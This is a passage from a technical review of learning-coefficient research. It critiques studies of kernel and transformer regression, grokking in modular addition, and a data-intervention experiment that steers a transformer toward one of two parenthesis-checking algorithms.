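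Generalization can fade without competition between two solutions. Kernel regression has a convex loss with no separate valleys, and training only passes through the ridge solution on the way to the minimum. In such a model, ridge has no local learning coefficient to compare with that of the memorizing solution.

The approximation to ridge is loose for short prompts. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the degree-three terms recover on average only 16/25, or 64 percent, of the true task vector. Adding a degree-five term would raise this to about 85 percent. Transformers matched ridge more closely than that, so they must learn some of the later terms early. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that this happens when the training tasks have little skewness.

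The theory also implies that the number of tasks matters less than how closely their statistics resemble those of a normal distribution. With only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and equal spread in every direction, a fixed-feature network generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized after a billion samples.

They tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, by training them on different sets of 256 tasks. Generalization faded as usual in networks trained on an ordinary random set. The tasks in two other sets were symmetric around zero, which removes skewness. One of these sets kept 30 percent of the fourth cumulant, a measure of how far a distribution's tails differ from those of a normal distribution, and the other had none. Networks trained on the set with 30 percent generalized for longer than usual, and those trained on the set with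 none kept generalizing throughout the run.

The compressed-size account does not easily explain this result. All three sets contain 256 tasks, so their tables should have similar sizes, and symmetry could only make a table shorter. Turnbull and Simon also argue that the small differences between the sets' memorizing solutions don't explain when memorization begins.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) likewise derives the contrast between few and many tasks from training dynamics alone. With ten tasks, the test loss rises during training, while with 100 it falls steadily. The training loss falls in both cases.

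The λ̂ account could still fit the experiment with 256 tasks if the solution that memorizes the set without a fourth cumulant has a higher learning coefficient. That would be plausible if the network needed more precise weights to tell those tasks apart from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon didn't estimate λ̂ for any of the sets. If the coefficients were equal, the difference in timing would have to come from the order in which the network learns the terms during training.

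## Rival solutions with the same training loss

In the polygon and regression studies, the sample size mattered because the more accurate solution was usually also the more complex one. When two solutions fit the training data equally well, the loss terms cancel and the free energy gap becomes

ΔF = Δλ log n + Δc.

If two solutions have equal constants but learning coefficients that differ by 2, the simpler solution is n² times as probable, which is 10,000 times at n = 100 and a million times at n = 1,000.

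The posterior can favor the more complex solution at small n, but only because of the lower-order terms. If these terms favor it by 10 units, the posterior switches to the simpler solution when 2 log n = 10, or n ≈ 148. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which uses the formula to compare two competing solutions, explicitly assumes that the lower-order terms cancel, which rules out such a switch.

On a fixed dataset, the posterior doesn't change during training. If a network reaches the complex solution first and the simple one much later, the coefficients can at best explain why it ended at the simple one. The training dynamics must account for the delay.

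### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is a delayed switch of this kind. A network fits its training data early, does badly on other data for a long time, and then abruptly improves on that other data. The usual test problem is addition modulo p, in which sums start again from zero after p − 1, as on a clock. With p = 53, 30 + 40 = 17. The network trains on some of the p² possible pairs of numbers.

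Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the first measurements during a weekend hackathon, reported in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They trained networks with one hidden layer and about 500 to 8,000 neurons. To get a network that could only memorize, they replaced addition with a random commutative operation, which has no rule to learn.

For networks that had learned addition, λ̂ grew linearly with the modulus p, at about 8p. For networks that had memorized the random operation, it grew quadratically, following 0.8p² almost exactly up to p = 25, apart from a constant offset. The networks trained on 80 percent of the p² pairs, so 0.8p² is the number of facts they had to memorize. Above p = 25 the quadratic fit got worse, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to the networks being too small to memorize everything.

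At p = 25, these two rules give a learning coefficient of about 200 for the generalizing solution and 500 for the memorizing one. They cross at p = 10, where both give 80, so memorizing should be the simpler solution for very small tables. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues found that in regression, the memorizing solution had the lower λ̂ when there were few tasks.

The estimates for the generalizing solutions were also fairly stable. At p = 53, different runs learned four to seven separate circuits for addition, but their estimates were within about 10 percent of each other. A network about three times as large had only a slightly higher λ̂.

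The agreement with theory is less certain than the scaling. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected 4p for a single circuit and suggest that the estimate is higher because the sampler measures two circuits at once. But they define the learning coefficient as twice the exponent of the volume, whereas λ is the exponent itself. If their code returned the usual λ̂, the matching theoretical value is 2p and the estimate is four times too high.

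A larger problem is that the two kinds of network were trained on different data. The random operation stands in for memorized addition, so the two coefficients do not describe solutions of the same loss function. The memorizing coefficient was also about as large as the number of training pairs, n, while the free energy formula requires n to be large compared with the complexity of the solution. The estimates support the ranking for moduli above about 10, but they do not support calculating the odds.

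If the memorizing coefficient also equals the number of training pairs when the modulus is fixed, then for p = 53 it would match the generalizing coefficient of 8p at 424 pairs, or 15 percent of the table. With fewer pairs, memorizing would be simpler than generalizing. Panickssery and Vaintrob didn't vary the share of pairs used for training. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, notes that a network that has grokked can return to memorizing if it continues training on a smaller dataset. That fits the prediction, though Tian's explanation is that less data changes which solutions exist.

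### Derived coefficients in the wrong order

In 2026, Cullen and colleagues returned to modular addition with a network whose learning coefficients they could derive. It has 2p inputs that mark the two numbers, K hidden units that square their input, p outputs and no biases. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower learning coefficient.

For the memorizing solution, they assume the hidden weights stay at their random starting values while the output weights fit the training data. This gives a coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For the generalizing solution, they use their formula for a typical solution, which gives K(3p − 1)/2.

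With the values in their main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing coefficient is between 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalizing coefficient is 80,896. By this measure, the generalizing solution is about 3 to 29 times as complex. Its coefficient is larger for any network to which the formulas apply, because (3p − 1)/2 is greater than p/2.

The memorizing formula counts only changes to the output weights, while the generalizing formula counts changes to all the weights, so their values are not directly comparable. If both formulas counted the same weights, either solution could have the lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues point out that the generalizing formula gives a reference value and that a trained network may be simpler. If only some hidden units make a distinct contribution, their number replaces K in the formula. The generalizing coefficient would then fall below the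 memorizing range if at most 35 of the network's 1,024 units made distinct contributions.

The reference value is also too high for these data. The training loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training pairs. The training set contains 40 percent of the 2,809 pairs, each with 53 outputs, for a total of about 59,500 outputs. If we count independent directions as the formula does, no solution can have a coefficient above about 29,800 on the training data, or about 74,400 on the full table. The formula assumes the inputs vary enough to reveal every change in the network's function, but pairs of marked numbers don't vary that much.

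Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ rose linearly with both p and K, as the generalizing formula predicts. But the upper value for memorizing, pK/2, and the number of weights, 3pK, also rise linearly with both, so the linear trend doesn't distinguish among the three. The result also conflicts with the 2023 project, in which λ̂ hardly depended on network size. The two projects used different activation functions and sampler settings, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

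### Falling λ̂ before and after generalization

Estimates made during training are the better evidence for their account. Across 100 random seeds, λ̂ rose to a peak after the network had fitted its training data, then fell while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. The sampler used only the training pairs, so the estimates did not directly measure generalization.

A network's own falling loss pushes λ̂ up, so the artifact that inflated some of the regression estimates can't explain the fall in λ̂. The sampled networks' loss must have dropped, as it did when λ̂ fell in the regression transformers. But as with those transformers, a network can become more tolerant of changes to its weights without any change in λ. The memorizing network's weights were also still changing at the peak, so its λ̂ there isn't the coefficient of a settled solution.

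After held-out accuracy leveled off, λ̂ kept falling while the average curvature of the loss began to rise, so λ̂ is not just a measure of average curvature. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the directions that remained important became steeper.

The absolute size of the estimates means little. λ̂ for the same trained network changed by orders of magnitude when the team varied only the sampler's step size and its pull toward the starting point, so they kept these settings fixed and compared estimates only with one another. At their setting of nβ = 30, for an estimate to match even the lowest derived value, 2,783, the sampled networks would need a loss about 93 above the trained network's, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only about 0.5.

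The 2023 project also tracked λ̂ during training, with less clear results. A commenter on the post could not find the start of generalization in the λ̂ curve and suggested that falling training loss explained the rise in λ̂. In the 2026 runs, λ̂ fell as held-out accuracy improved, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

### The length of the delay

Cullen and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced the gap between training and held-out accuracy, averaged over the run, and lowered the peak in λ̂. They don't use the coefficients to predict the delay, and they call the link between the two results an interpretation. A higher learning rate could shorten the delay for other reasons, leaving λ̂ less time to climb.

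Lakkapragada, who also ran the inconclusive test on the polygons, made the most direct attempt to predict the grokking delay. The experiment used 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53 with 40 percent of the pairs. For the 168 that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated λ̂ before and after the transition and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line had a negative slope, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in the delay.

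Even the direction of the slope is hard to interpret, because Lakkapragada defines the change as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, which is positive if grokking lowers the free energy, but then describes it as negative. A negative slope could therefore mean that larger drops came either earlier or later, depending on which convention the plot uses. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that hadn't grokked by the end of training, some of which might have grokked with more time.

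Lakkapragada also mentions the opposite ranking on a regression problem with sine waves, where a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower λ̂ than a small model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so they don't compete within one posterior, but the case shows that a memorizing solution need not have the higher coefficient.

Other researchers predict the delay without a learning coefficient but disagree about the form of the law. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a delay roughly proportional to one over the learning rate, while in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the logarithm of the delay grows this way. Halving the learning rate would double the delay under the first law and roughly square it under the second.

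### Choosing between two algorithms

In the work described so far in this section, researchers measured coefficients without trying to change them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which of two algorithms a transformer learns by using the training data to change both algorithms' coefficients.

The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The sequence (()()) is, but ())(() isn't, because nothing is open when its second closing parenthesis appears. The training data contain no sequences like the second one, which are incorrectly nested but have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network can therefore classify all the training data correctly with either of two algorithms. Nested checks the nesting, while Equal-Count only compares the two totals.

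A network's score on the excluded sequences shows which algorithm it has learned. Nested rejects them all and scores 1, while Equal-Count accepts them all and scores 0. In earlier work, networks trained on the same data tended to cluster around one algorithm or the other, depending partly on their random starting weights.

Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one algorithm's coefficient more than the other's. For each example, they estimated its susceptibility, the rate at which λ̂ at a given solution changes as the example gets more weight in the training data. They could calculate this without retraining, from how the loss on that example varied with the average loss across sampled weights.

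They did this for 1,024 examples and compared the three existing networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two types of example stood out.

- **Almost nested** sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in (()))). Their susceptibility was higher at Nested.
- **Almost equal** sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and for at least half their length have more closing than opening parentheses so far, as in ))(). Their susceptibility was higher at Equal-Count.

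Both algorithms correctly reject both types. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new examples of each type and used them to replace part of the 100,000 incorrect sequences in the training data, leaving the 100,000 correct sequences unchanged. They then estimated λ̂ for 15 of the old networks on the new data, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset, with ten starting points and ten orderings of the data.

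| Training data | λ̂ at Nested | λ̂ at Equal-Count | Mean score of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| More almost equal | falls strongly | falls less | 0.497 |

As planned, the first intervention made Nested more complex, as measured by λ̂, and all 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The second was meant to make Equal-Count more complex but lowered λ̂ at both solutions. The estimate fell further at Nested, so the gap still moved in the intended direction, and the outcome shifted toward Nested. If every network followed one algorithm exactly, the share that learned Nested would have risen from 31 to about 50 percent.

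Wang and Murfet suggest that the second intervention was too large for a method based on small changes. They had added four copies of 19,000 almost equal sequences, which made this type about 20 times as common. In the other dataset, almost nested sequences became about 70 times as common because they were rarer to begin with, which may be why that intervention had the stronger effect. According to the published numbers, the second dataset also had about 9,000 more incorrect sequences than correct ones. This change was smaller but could have its own effect.

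### What the intervention changed

Because Wang and Murfet chose the data and trained new networks from scratch, the experiment is strong evidence that the change in data caused the change in algorithm. The remaining question is whether the learning coefficient mediated this effect.

There is a mathematical reason for doubt. Wang and Murfet assume that both algorithms have zero loss on every possible example. For such a solution, changing how common each type of example is, without removing any type, multiplies the loss near the solution by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Such a factor can't change the exponent at which the volume shrinks, so it can't change λ.

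For example, suppose a model has two weights, and one type of example has loss w₁² while another has loss w₂². If q is the share of the first type, the average loss is qw₁² + (1 − q)w₂², and λ = 1 for every q between 0 and 1. But the free energy depends on q, because its constant term contains ½ log q + ½ log(1 − q). Increasing q from 0.005 to 0.37, which is about how much the share of almost nested sequences among the incorrect ones changes, raises the free energy by about 1.9 units.

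In the ideal case, then, the intervention acts through the lower-order terms. λ̂ can still change because the sampler visits weights with some excess loss, and its strong pull toward the starting point makes the estimate depend on how steep the loss is. Trained networks never reach exactly zero loss, so this argument is only approximate for them, but the experiment is still better described as changing the estimated complexity at one scale than as changing λ.

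The two algorithms' losses may also differ. Both classify the training data perfectly, but the loss also depends on the network's confidence. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.0001 in loss changes the free energy by 20 units, while a difference of 1 in λ changes it by 12. Adding examples that one algorithm classifies less confidently could therefore shift the posterior by changing the loss.

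The mix of outcomes doesn't look like draws from a posterior at this sample size. A difference of 1 in λ would make one algorithm 200,000 times as probable as the other. For the posterior odds to be only 69 to 31 in favor of Equal-Count, the two free energies would have to be within 0.8 of each other. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for two such different algorithms, and it would have to happen again on the third dataset, where the odds are nearly equal.

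Wang and Murfet acknowledge assuming that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors. They count the retraining results, along with earlier work, as evidence for this assumption. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that SGD tended to end at solutions with low λ̂, but it favored a different group of solutions from the posterior. The two distributions agreed only after they tempered one of them by an amount chosen to fit the SGD runs.

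The new examples could also have changed what the networks learned more directly. An almost nested sequence has no error except the surplus at the end, so a network can reject it by counting precisely. An almost equal sequence goes wrong early and stays wrong for much of its length, so its nesting error is easy to notice, but its totals differ by only two. Each dataset may have given the networks more practice at the skill one algorithm needs. This explanation predicts the same results without referring to complexity.

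Separating the two explanations would require data that change the gap in λ̂ without changing how quickly a network learns each algorithm. Gibson and colleagues did the reverse with Markov chains, changing how quickly one circuit learned but not the loss or λ. A comparison with examples chosen by a criterion unrelated to the posterior, such as gradient size, would also help, because it could show whether susceptibilities predict the outcome better.
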